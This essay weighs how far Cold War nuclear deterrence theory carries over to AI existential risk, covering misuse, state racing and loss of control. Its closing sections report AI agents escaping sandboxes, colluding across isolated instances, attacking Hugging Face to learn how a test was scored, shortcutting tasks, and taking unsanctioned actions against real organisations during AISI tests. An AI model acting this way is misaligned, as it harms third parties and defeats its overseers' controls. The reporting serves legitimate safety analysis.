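# Where the comparison between AI existential risk and Cold War nuclear strategy breaks down

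## The nuclear strategists and the AI writers who invoke them

The defense intellectuals were the civilian analysts who developed American nuclear strategy from the late 1940s to the 1960s. Many worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that did much of its early work for the US Air Force; others held university posts. They came from economics, mathematics, physics and political science, and they advised generals, defense secretaries and presidents on wars in which both sides would use nuclear weapons, which had never happened.

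Writers on artificial intelligence sometimes compare the nuclear strategists with the people in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government who reason about how to avoid an existential catastrophe from AI, called "AI risk strategists" here. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Both groups study a disaster that has not happened, and both ask governments to act on their reasoning before it does. It is harder to tell whether the nuclear strategists' conclusions also apply to AI, because that depends on what those conclusions were and on what exactly people fear from AI.

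### The strategists and their problem

Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he gave up studying sea power within days and began *The Absolute Weapon*, a book on nuclear strategy that he edited and contributed two chapters to. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) pointed out that before the bomb, air defence had some hope of keeping pace with attack. Fighters and anti-aircraft guns worked well against bombers. Defences could not stop long-range rockets, but each rocket was an expensive way to deliver one inaccurate blow. A single atomic bomb could wreck a city, so stopping most attackers was no longer enough.

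Until the bomb, Brodie wrote, "the chief purpose of our military establishment has been to win wars". In his best-known sentence, he continued, "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He did not think the bomb would avert war by itself. In passages that Arms Control Wonk (2012) reproduces, he called it a weapon for aggressors, since it rewarded surprise, and argued that the first step in any American security programme was to guarantee the country's ability to retaliate in kind after an attack. Even then, he thought, the bomb might deter direct aggression against great powers but leave in place the political crises from which wars grow.

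The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. During the 1950s, as the historian Benjamin Wilson recounts in Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), both countries built large arsenals of intercontinental bombers and ballistic missiles that could carry out devastating attacks very quickly. Brodie's guarantee became hard to keep because a country with hundreds of bombs might lose most of them on the ground in the first hour. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who came to RAND in the early 1950s and studied where the Air Force should base its bombers, wrote about that vulnerability, most famously in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He and his wife Roberta, a historian of intelligence, later advised the Kennedy administration during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

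Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work in game theory, studied how adversaries bargain when each can destroy the other. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* retells his image of two people standing in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, because the fire would kill both, but either can behave recklessly enough to raise the chance of an accident. Schelling also wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) with Morton Halperin, one of the founding texts of arms control. Members of the Harvard-MIT seminar behind the book went into government and contributed to the first US-Soviet arms control agreement of 1972.

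Herman Kahn of RAND was the most notorious of the four. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* recounts that in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he estimated that a war with the Soviet Union might kill as many as 160 million Americans, but maintained that "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors" would still be possible. The science writer James Newman called the book "a moral tract on mass murder". Stanley Kubrick drew on Kahn, Wohlstetter and others for the title character of *Dr. Strangelove*.

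These men had no single doctrine. Brodie and Wohlstetter quarrelled so badly that in 1963 Brodie accused his colleague of a security violation, and RAND dismissed Wohlstetter. But they shared a sense of urgency. Daniel Ellsberg, who spent his first summer at RAND in 1958, remembered seventy-hour weeks among people who believed they were literally working to save the world. He and another analyst, both in their late twenties, stayed out of RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

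### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an act by shaping what the other side expects to follow from it. Deterrence by punishment relies on threatening to hurt whoever commits the act. The United States, for example, warned that it would answer a Soviet nuclear attack by destroying targets in the Soviet Union. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. For example, a country that puts its missiles in hardened underground silos gives an attacker less hope of destroying them.

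A first strike is an attack that aims to cripple the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, such as a surprise missile salvo against all of its bomber bases. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The standard example is a missile submarine that the enemy cannot find. The concept of second-strike capability turns Brodie's "retaliation in kind" into a requirement for the design of forces.

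Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. Two countries that keep all their missiles on hidden submarines can wait out a false alarm. If they instead relied on bombers parked on a few open airfields, each would have a reason to launch before the other did. They might then go to war even though both governments wanted peace, because each would worry that the other would strike out of fear.

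If a secure retaliatory force keeps the enemy calm, each side has an interest in the safety of the other side's weapons. Even defending cities can be dangerous, because a country with good enough defences could strike first and expect to survive the weakened retaliation. Its rival has to plan for that, perhaps by building more missiles or launching sooner.

Even so, the meaning of "stability" could shift. Wilson argues in Skipped History's *Preparing for Peace by Preparing for Nuclear War* that people with no training in nuclear strategy invented the term "strategic stability" in the 1950s and borrowed the concept from elsewhere. In *Strange Stability*, a review of Wilson's book, Matias (2026) concludes from it that experts could make the word mean whatever they needed at the moment, and suspects that "safety" and "alignment" are now used the same way in arguments about AI. The narrow definition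 of crisis stability is less flexible, because one can ask of any particular pair of arsenals whether the side that fires first comes out ahead.

### Three sources of existential risk from AI

In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI research and development signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This made the nuclear comparison prominent in the public debate, and it drew objections early. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, quotes the statement and calls equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack misleadingly simple. It proposes nuclear winter, the slower climatic aftermath of a nuclear war, as the better model.

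Much of the concern is about systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, and superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People in the field often state a personal probability of catastrophe, called p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine these odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others mean something broader.

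A single probability also combines dangers that work in different ways. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats rogue actors, rival states and uncontrolled AI as separate threats. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The most familiar of these dangers is deliberate misuse, in which people use AI to do great harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking the computers a country depends on. In a June working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson reports that a leading technologist described to him a "respiratory AIDS" that an unguarded model might help someone create (Ferguson 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). In a case like this, the malice is human and the AI does what its user asks, but AI gives more people the skill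 to act on such malice.

States racing for AI could come into conflict without a terrorist or a faulty machine if one government believes a rival is about to gain a decisive lead and acts before that happens. Ferguson's example is Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might move to control the island and its factories if it feared an American cyberattack it could not match. David Frelinger of RAND discusses the race in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about a paper he wrote with Karl Mueller. He argues that the race depends on expectations about the future, which gives governments many chances to misread each other. A war over AGI could therefore break out even if AGI never arrived.

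Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The usual fear is that a misaligned AI, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, will be capable enough to keep people from interfering. Ferguson borrows the example of horses from Matthew Lowenstein, another historian. Horses multiplied while people needed them, and their population collapsed once engines did the work, though nobody bore them ill will. The example shows how a weaker party can lose out to a stronger one that has no use for it, but separate evidence is needed to show that AI systems will come to have aims of their own. Some milder evidence comes from Garton Ash (2026), who notes in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that within a few months agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken out of their "sandboxes", the closed environments in which developers run them, and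 hacked into outside systems. These episodes show AI agents crossing limits their developers had set, though none left people permanently unable to stop a system.

The three dangers can worsen one another, since a government in a hurry may skip checks on a system it does not understand, and criminals may obtain a model that a country built for its own advantage. A remedy for one danger can also make another worse. Jim Mitre gives two examples in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). A crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project might secure an American lead, but it might also push China into racing. A moratorium would guard against a rogue AI, at the risk that China or another country races ahead and turns the technology into a weapon.

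A lesson from the Cold War may hold for one AI danger and fail for another. The nuclear strategists studied governments that feared each other's weapons, and that part of the AI problem looks familiar. Misuse of AI by small groups has a counterpart in the fear of nuclear terrorism, which was never central to the strategists' work. Loss of control to a misaligned system has the weakest precedent, because nuclear weapons had no aims of their own.

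### Kahn's case for thinking about the unthinkable

The nuclear strategists' argument that AI writers can most easily adopt is the one for doing this kind of work at all. Kahn (1962) made it in *In Defense of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, in reply to critics of *On Thermonuclear War*. He complained that much of their criticism was about whether anyone should have written such a book, not whether his views were correct. He began with forced prostitution, which lasted longer in Victorian England than on the Continent partly because respectable people could not talk about it. He thought silence about a danger was harmless only where thought could do nothing to reduce it.

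Kahn sorted the objections into three: that nobody should think about nuclear war in detail, that only the military or the government should do so, and that the results should stay secret. He spent most of his effort answering the claim that detailed thought makes planners callous, or that only callous people would take it up. He compared planners to surgeons. Nobody shows a surgeon pictures of the patient's children during an operation, or expects a surgical textbook to call a tumour deplorable. Some surgeons may even be repressed sadists, he argued, and their patients still benefit. He also answered critics who said that reason is useless where leaders behave irrationally, arguing that an engineer can design a safety system for an insane asylum by taking the inmates' irrationality into account.

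His case for public debate was more tentative. He argued that laymen in a democracy have to decide when experts disagree, and that people outside official channels may have ideas that officials lack. He admitted that some technical facts had to stay secret and that he was not certain the objections to open discussion were wrong. He also warned that assuming the worst was inevitable would lead to defeatism and might build pressure for a preventive war.

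The comparison with a surgeon is the weak point in this argument. People trust a surgeon's detachment because patients recover or die, and other surgeons can learn from the result. Kahn had no comparable record to learn from, and AI risk strategists don't have one either. The comparison answers the charge that detachment is immoral, but it cannot show that the detached analyst's conclusions are correct.

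Another step in Kahn's argument fits AI less well, because he took the weapons as given. He reasoned that since thermonuclear bombs existed and most Americans were unwilling to accept either substantial unilateral disarmament or a preventive war, the country had to think about living with the bombs. Superintelligence does not exist yet, whether to build it is still undecided, and some people want a moratorium. An AI writer who adopts Kahn's defence of cold analysis therefore has to apply it to a moratorium too, and cannot use Kahn to rule one out.

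### Who makes the comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Kahn in their introduction and call for "thinking about the unthinkable" in the case of AI. They also go well beyond his defence of inquiry by proposing a doctrine on the nuclear model, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Kahn's argument justifies the inquiry whatever its conclusion, so the doctrine needs support of its own.

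Ferguson looks to Henry Kissinger, who published *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* in 1957 while an academic. In Ferguson's reading, Kissinger saw that nobody would believe a threat of all-out nuclear war because it risked Armageddon, so he looked for limited options instead. Ferguson writes that the world now "desperately" needs someone of Kissinger's breadth to write the equivalent book on AI, and he gives his own paper the title he thinks that book should have. He admits that academic theorists never accepted Kissinger's theory of limited nuclear war, although it became integral to NATO's plans.

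Ferguson also draws a closer parallel, which he calls "admittedly imperfect". He compares the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 with the months when the United States had Mythos, an Anthropic model that is strong at finding software flaws, and China had no equal. From this he argues for arms control between the two countries, including a non-proliferation regime for models of that level. The precedent only partly supports him because, as he says himself, the Soviet Union did not feel ready to discuss limits until it had caught up. He expects China to negotiate while it is behind because it is vulnerable, but he cannot draw that judgement about China's present interests from the Cold War record.

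Critics of AI developers also use the comparison. Common Dreams accuses the people who build advanced AI of being "the Herman Kahns of our time". But Kahn analysed weapons that others had built, while these people build the technology themselves, and some of them also warn of its danger.

Matias, who works on technology policy and says he is neither a historian of science nor a nuclear expert, compares nuclear experts with AI experts. Wilson's book describes scientists, among them the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who campaigned for arms control in public while they worked for weapons makers in private. Matias sees the same pattern in technologists who hold that only more research on dangerous systems can protect society, and he wonders whether well-funded warnings about future AI are a bid for money and influence. Historians who write on AI and the nuclear age have tended to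 compare other things. Ferguson compares the need for a strategist then and now, and mentions those who warn of extinction only as one extreme of the debate over regulation. Garton Ash compares events, asking whether an AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would bring countries together, and fears that it would not.

The parallel bears on how far to trust the experts, but it does not settle whether AI is dangerous, because an expert with a financial interest in a danger can still be right about it. Matias cites a naval officer, Michael Axel, who observed in his own review of Wilson's book that policymakers rely on speculative forecasts when a weapon is rarely used. Outsiders then have little besides reputation by which to judge the forecasters, and the forecasters' interests matter more than they would in a field with a record of results.

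Military scholars return to Cold War theory for a practical reason. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from West Point's Modern War Institute, contends that strategic studies has no body of thought to rival nuclear deterrence theory on questions such as mutual vulnerability and managing escalation, and expects people who work on AI and stability to keep borrowing from it. At RAND, Frelinger and Mueller have returned to the same questions, and want the United States to put avoiding conflict on the way to AGI ahead of winning whatever the consequences. Both works are about how governments behave, where the old theory has the best chance of applying. *We're all going to die?*, by a political scientist, asks about the AI itself and doubts that the theory applies there, because deterrence needs a target that can be hurt and already works less well on terrorist groups than on states.

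## When a difference defeats an analogy

Anyone who applies a conclusion about the Cold War to AI is arguing by analogy. The arguer sees that two cases share some features and infers that a further feature of the first also belongs to the second. The philosopher Paul Bartha, who sets out this form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), calls the first case the source and the second the target. Here the source is the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the target is the development of advanced AI. Such an argument never makes its conclusion certain. Easwaran points out in a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning* that people typically use analogies on subjects they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments.

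Critics of the nuclear comparison often list differences, but the number of differences shows little because some have no bearing on the conclusion. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, retells an example from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The Earth and the Moon are both spherical, and the Earth has people, so somebody might infer that the Moon has them too. That inference fails because people need an atmosphere and the Moon has none. Galileo drew a different inference from the same pair in 1610. He saw points of light on the Moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight, knew that mountains on Earth catch the sun in this way, and concluded that the Moon has mountains. The Moon's lack of air didn't weaken his argument, because it was about light and shadow.

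Hesse held that an analogy fails if the target lacks an essential property of the source. Physicists had modelled heat as a flowing fluid, and in her view the model became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Bartha objects that whether a property is essential depends on what the arguer wants to infer. In his test, the arguer first explains what connects the shared features to the feature being inferred in the source, then checks whether the target lacks anything that connection depends on. For deterrence, that means explaining why the threat of retaliation restrained Moscow and Washington, then asking whether each part of the explanation also holds for AI.

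Courts reason this way when they extend a precedent. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because she had no chance to inspect the contents. Another court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But a workman hurt by a defective crane could not rely on it, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects. The outcome depended on whether the victim could have checked, even though a lift has much more in common with a crane than with a bottle of ginger beer.

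Some differences even help an analogy. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but the case for life is stronger for ancient Mars because cold works against life. A difference between AI and nuclear weapons may likewise make AI risk strategists' task easier.

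Whether a difference defeats an analogy also depends on how much the analogy has to prove. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does. The logician Susan Stebbing later found this argument suggestive because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew too little about the planets. An analogy can show that an idea deserves study but still be too weak to show that a government should act on it.

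### Four claims

People use the comparison between defense intellectuals and AI risk strategists to support at least four claims, which rely on different features of the Cold War.

One claim is that AI risk researchers and nuclear strategists use similar methods to reason about an event without precedent. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an independent research institution for AI, with RAND as its example. It calls the analogy useful "not because AI is comparable to nuclear weapons" but because both technologies raised strategic questions for which existing ideas were inadequate. It also observes that "AI safety" means at least four different things to different communities, so summits and bills use the term for different problems. A new technology could create this confusion without resembling nuclear weapons. The claim about method would be weaker if the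 nuclear strategists had much better evidence to reason from.

Another claim is that AI risk experts play the same advisory role as Cold War nuclear experts did. *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (EAs), who try to work out how to do the most good, recommends a study by Adler of the scientists and strategists whose ideas led to nuclear arms control. The post calls them "in many ways similar to the EA community" and concludes that expert communities can sway powerful institutions. Matias finds the same likeness worrying, because advising the government brought the nuclear experts money and power. RAND, which employed nuclear strategists during the Cold War, also employs the scientist who wrote Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and who considers pandemics and nuclear war more tangible than AI doom. All of this holds only if governments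 make the decisions and experts can reach them.

The claim about doctrine is far more demanding. It says that deterrence itself carries over to AI, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose with MAIM. To the extent that nuclear deterrence worked, it worked on governments that wanted to survive, could hardly launch an attack anonymously, and expected retaliation. A deterrent for AI needs an equivalent of each of these conditions.

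Some people take hope from the way the Cold War ended. In a Hoover Institution working paper, Ferguson (2026) argues for a rapid détente based on AI arms control. He draws on the late 1950s and early 1960s, when he sees comparable races in nuclear weapons and illegal narcotics. How much hope the precedent offers depends on why the peace held. If deterrence kept it, the AI race needs a deterrent that works, and if negotiated limits kept it, the race needs limits that each side can check. The Cold War also had near misses, and to the extent that luck kept the peace, there is no lesson to apply to AI.

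The table matches these claims with the differences that people most often raise, and takes each difference at full strength.

| Difference | Claim it threatens | What the claim relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent: the AI itself may become the adversary | Doctrine, hope | An adversary that fears loss and understands threats |
| Knowledge: experts disagree about what the danger is | Method | Agreed facts from which to work out the consequences |
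| Testing: a trial may not show how a system will behave when it matters | Method | Weapons whose effects engineers could measure beforehand |
| Ownership: companies build the technology | Advisory role | A government that owns the weapons and can act on advice |
| Deterrence: states threaten sabotage before a rival succeeds, in place of retaliation after an attack | Doctrine, hope | An unmistakable attack that triggers the response |

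No difference in the table threatens every claim, and the change of opponent counts against deterrence mainly where the fear is loss of control.

### Hatz's review of the nuclear lessons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the most systematic defence of the comparison. It reviews 43 works in English that draw on nuclear history for insights into the risks or governance of AI. Sophia Hatz, who works on peace and conflict at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, selected works by their titles, abstracts and introductions, and then followed up their reference lists. She excluded works that made no recommendations, engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, or proposed only extending existing treaties to AI weapons. Some of the 43 study the first years of nuclear technology, and others study strategy between states,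 international institutions or the regulation of nuclear power.

These works acknowledge the differences. AI is software with uses across the whole economy, while nuclear weapons are physical objects with a narrow purpose. AI is also advancing faster, private companies lead its development, and inspectors would find it harder to monitor. Governments don't share a view of its risks, as they did of nuclear risks after Hiroshima. Hatz's lists leave out the possibility that the AI becomes the opponent, perhaps because most of the works are about what governments and regulators should do. But the Modern War Institute raises that possibility, and finds no nuclear equivalent to the problem of keeping a superintelligent system's aims compatible with a state's.

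Hatz's main finding is that the comparison has several uses that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. It gives people a vocabulary for describing rivalry between states and a way to warn against policies that failed in the nuclear case or would fail for AI. It also makes radical proposals respectable, because serious people once considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. She argues that critics who only list differences overlook these uses.

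She is most convincing about radical proposals, where her conclusion is as modest as Reid's. If Niels Bohr could propose international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, a similar plan for AI deserves a hearing. The nuclear plan failed, and the precedent gives no reason to expect that one for AI would succeed.

The warnings are more mixed than Hatz allows. She says that for this purpose the differences are "precisely what generate insight". That is true of one of her examples, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material. Many of the works express doubt that an agency built on its model could keep track of fast-changing software, so the lesson comes from a difference. But she also cites the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.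 The lesson for AI is that a rival will reject a plan that locks in someone else's lead. This is an ordinary argument from analogy, and it holds only if China, say, would see an American plan as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's. The philosopher Toby Ord's lesson from the Manhattan Project has the same form. Soviet spies got through the project's security, so AI developers should not put off safety work in the belief that they can keep their lead secret. Hatz is right that such lessons do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be alike overall, but the two cases must match on the feature that produced the failure.

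Her example of a useful vocabulary is MAIM, which is both a set of terms and a recommendation to governments, but the terms fit more than one recommendation. MAIM relies on threats to attack a rival's AI infrastructure. Hatz also describes a proposal by Seth Baum and others in which states would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks such infrastructure. Both borrow from nuclear deterrence, but MAIM relies on threatening the attacks that the other proposal tries to prevent. Nuclear terms help state this disagreement precisely, but settling it requires evidence about AI.

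The doubts about an IAEA for AI also apply to deterrence. If governments cannot see how far a rival's AI has advanced, inspectors will struggle to check an agreement, and a state relying on MAIM will struggle to know when to act. An advocate can reply that some parts of AI development are easy to see. Hatz reports Mauricio Baker's argument that verification might become manageable if it concentrated on chips. That reply may be correct, but then the reason to adopt MAIM would be facts about chips, and the Cold War would be only the source of the idea.

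Her review can't show whether the comparison does more good than harm, because she looked for works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Some critics think the framing itself does damage. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the framing inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. CISAC warns that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack may revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. The history of science has a precedent for an analogy directing a search as well as suggesting an answer. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks, so they searched the light that atoms give off for the patterns of a vibrating fork. Quantum mechanics later supplied an entirely different explanation.

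### Keeping the precedent because readers know it

Fujimoto and Benz deliberately keep the nuclear precedent in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026), a position paper on AI in weapons and military command written at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. They admit that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly, but say they value clarity and practical use above an exact match. They chose nuclear arms control because they consider the stakes comparable and because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building agreements that each could verify. They add that AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence, which makes the concepts an efficient way to explain strategic stability.

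That last reason is about communication, because a concept that readers already know saves time whether or not it fits the new case. Readers may also share few intuitions about the concept. Later in the paper, Fujimoto and Benz advise AI experts to learn how arms control specialists understand stability, verification and deterrence. They also expect newcomers to question whether deterrence needs the capacity for catastrophic retaliation.

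Fujimoto and Benz's own evidence suggests that the means of verification do not carry over to AI, which weakens their point about verifiable agreements. They describe how inspectors enforced the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would reveal what an AI system will do. They find a closer parallel in the Biological Weapons Convention. In biology, as in AI, governments and private companies both do the research, many countries have the skills, and most of the technology has peaceful uses. Decades of negotiation have failed to give that treaty a formal verification regime, and they expect military AI to be harder still.

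By Bartha's test, this difference removes what the nuclear agreements relied on. It weakens the paper's main proposal less, that AI researchers should help to invent the missing tools, for example by studying whether limits on computing power would reduce military risks. Nuclear arms control can show the purpose of such tools, even if it cannot supply them. Fujimoto and Benz go further when they hope that humanity "may once again embrace the triumph of peace and security", as they say it did after the Cold War. They concede that arms control may not succeed as they assume, and that nations with advanced AI seem unwilling to open their military systems to inspection. They cite the February 2026 expiry of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, as a sign of that political reality.

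## A rival government and a machine that may become the opponent

New START was an agreement between two governments that would have existed without it. Cold War nuclear strategists could likewise take the Soviet government's existence for granted. Whatever Brodie or Wohlstetter recommended, the Soviet leadership would still have territory to hold, an ideology and a memory of the German invasion, and the strategists had to work out how it would react. A misaligned AI that escaped human control would have no such history, only whatever aims its training had produced, and the people trying to regain control might be the ones who had trained it.

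People who fear a loss of control see a limit to the nuclear precedent here. Deterrence theory is about influencing an opponent that already exists. It doesn't settle whether or how to build a machine that could become one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write on the dangers of AI, take the most extreme position. In a 2025 book, quoted in Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that if any group "anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. On that view, it doesn't matter which country builds it or whom that country wants to deter.

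Zweibelson, a military theorist, draws on the theory of war to argue that the opponent may become the machine itself rather than a rival government. Many of his colleagues hold that technology changes how people fight but not the nature of war. He thinks this may be true while people fight each other with tools that "obey the human hand", but doubtful once a tool forms a view of war that its designers neither expected nor understand. He still wants the "Free World" to win the race to AGI, so a person can accept that the machine may become the opponent and want it built anyway.

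Developers can also build an AI system without choosing its aims. Zweibelson compares a car's brakes with an AI model on board. If the brakes fail, engineers can find the broken part, but if the model makes a fatal decision, nobody can identify which of its billions of numbers were responsible. Developers adjust those numbers through training until the model behaves well on the cases they check. The model may still have learned to do something other than what they wanted, as long as it earned the same reward in training.

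Nuclear strategists argued constantly about what to build, and crisis stability gave them a reason to leave some things unbuilt, such as defences for cities. In October 1949, before most of them had started work on these questions, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead the following January, after his advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build one too. Some of the scientists had moral objections, but the strategic arguments on both sides depended on what Moscow would do. Without an enemy, the United States would still have faced the risk of a hydrogen bomb accident, but it would not have needed a theory of deterrence. A misaligned superintelligence, by contrast, would be dangerous even if there were only one country.

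### The missile gap

The argument also assumes that the strategists knew their opponent, but they knew it less well than they thought. When Ellsberg arrived at RAND in the summer of 1958, he read secret forecasts of the Soviet missile force. The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred intercontinental missiles, possibly as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

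By Ellsberg's account, American intelligence established in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The United States had about forty. Earlier estimates of the Soviet force had been too high, the second such mistake in a few years. In the mid-1950s American intelligence had forecast hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, but in 1956 there were about thirty of the M-4, the jet that had caused much of the alarm.

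Ellsberg concluded that his colleagues had misjudged Soviet aims as well as the number of Soviet missiles. Only from 1959 to 1962 might Moscow have built enough missiles to disarm the United States in a surprise attack, and it had not tried. That was hard to reconcile with the common belief at RAND that the Soviet leaders, like Hitler, meant to conquer the world.

The strategists were wrong about their opponent's weapons and probably about its aims, but they were right that it was a government whose leaders wanted to stay alive and in power. Deterrence relied mainly on that. A planner who overestimated the number of Soviet missiles would buy too many in response, which was expensive and somewhat dangerous, but Soviet leaders would still have reason to fear retaliation. With a misaligned AI, planners might also not know whether the system values anything they could threaten.

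The missile gap also weakens the idea that Soviet interests formed independently of American choices. The United States built up its missiles to close a gap that did not exist. In October 1961 an American official said in a speech that Washington knew the true balance, and the humiliation may have helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the following year. American decisions clearly affected what Soviet leaders feared and wanted. The two cases still differ in a narrower way. American decisions had not created the Soviet state, and American restraint would not have made it disappear, whereas not building a superintelligence would remove that particular opponent altogether.

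### Kahn's doomsday machine

The nuclear strategists did think about one device that threatened its own builders. In *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn imagined a doomsday machine that could destroy all human life. Its owners would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer, which would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. The machine made sense as a deterrent because no enemy could hope that an American president would lose his nerve. Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it well enough, and a single failure would automatically kill too many people.

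Governments have since built or threatened milder versions. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for retaliating if a strike cuts off the leadership. It bypasses the normal chain of command and gives lower levels the authority to launch. North Korea said in 2022 that an attack endangering its nuclear command would trigger a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately".

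These machines can act without a fresh order from a leader, as a misaligned AI might, but the machines have no aims. Kahn's computer would wait forever for its trigger, and if a technician cut the cable to the bombs, it would not look for another. Its designers could in principle list every way it might go off by mistake, and it would never devise a new one. An AI system that pursues a goal can find a way round an obstacle, including one its developers did not think of.

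In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman writes that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety, he writes, is "also about controlling an intelligent system that might outfox its creators". He contrasts such a system with the doomsday device, which he calls a rudimentary object. The problem of controlling people remains, because a company that trains a powerful model still needs to stop employees from stealing it and governments from misusing it.

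Kahn's example nevertheless helps people who want restraint on AI. He was a nuclear strategist willing to consider grim options, yet he decided that no one should build a device that might have deterred Moscow better than anything else, because its owners could not correct a mistake in time. The same reason applies to any system that its developers could not stop, whether or not it has aims, so people who doubt that machines can become opponents can still use it.

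### The attack on Hugging Face

Until recently, the idea of a machine with unwanted aims rested mostly on theory and laboratory demonstrations. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million AI models. OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days at the company. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

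OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The company meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

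The investigators judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken in the specified way, and many of the agents had been working on one of these. The agents soon found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

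The agents also recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, meaning Hugging Face's computers. Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A third avoided anything that might shut down Hugging Face's machines but continued with the rest of the attack. The investigators found that such hesitation very rarely changed what the agents did.

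### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

A similar case emerged in Britain on 28 July, when the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

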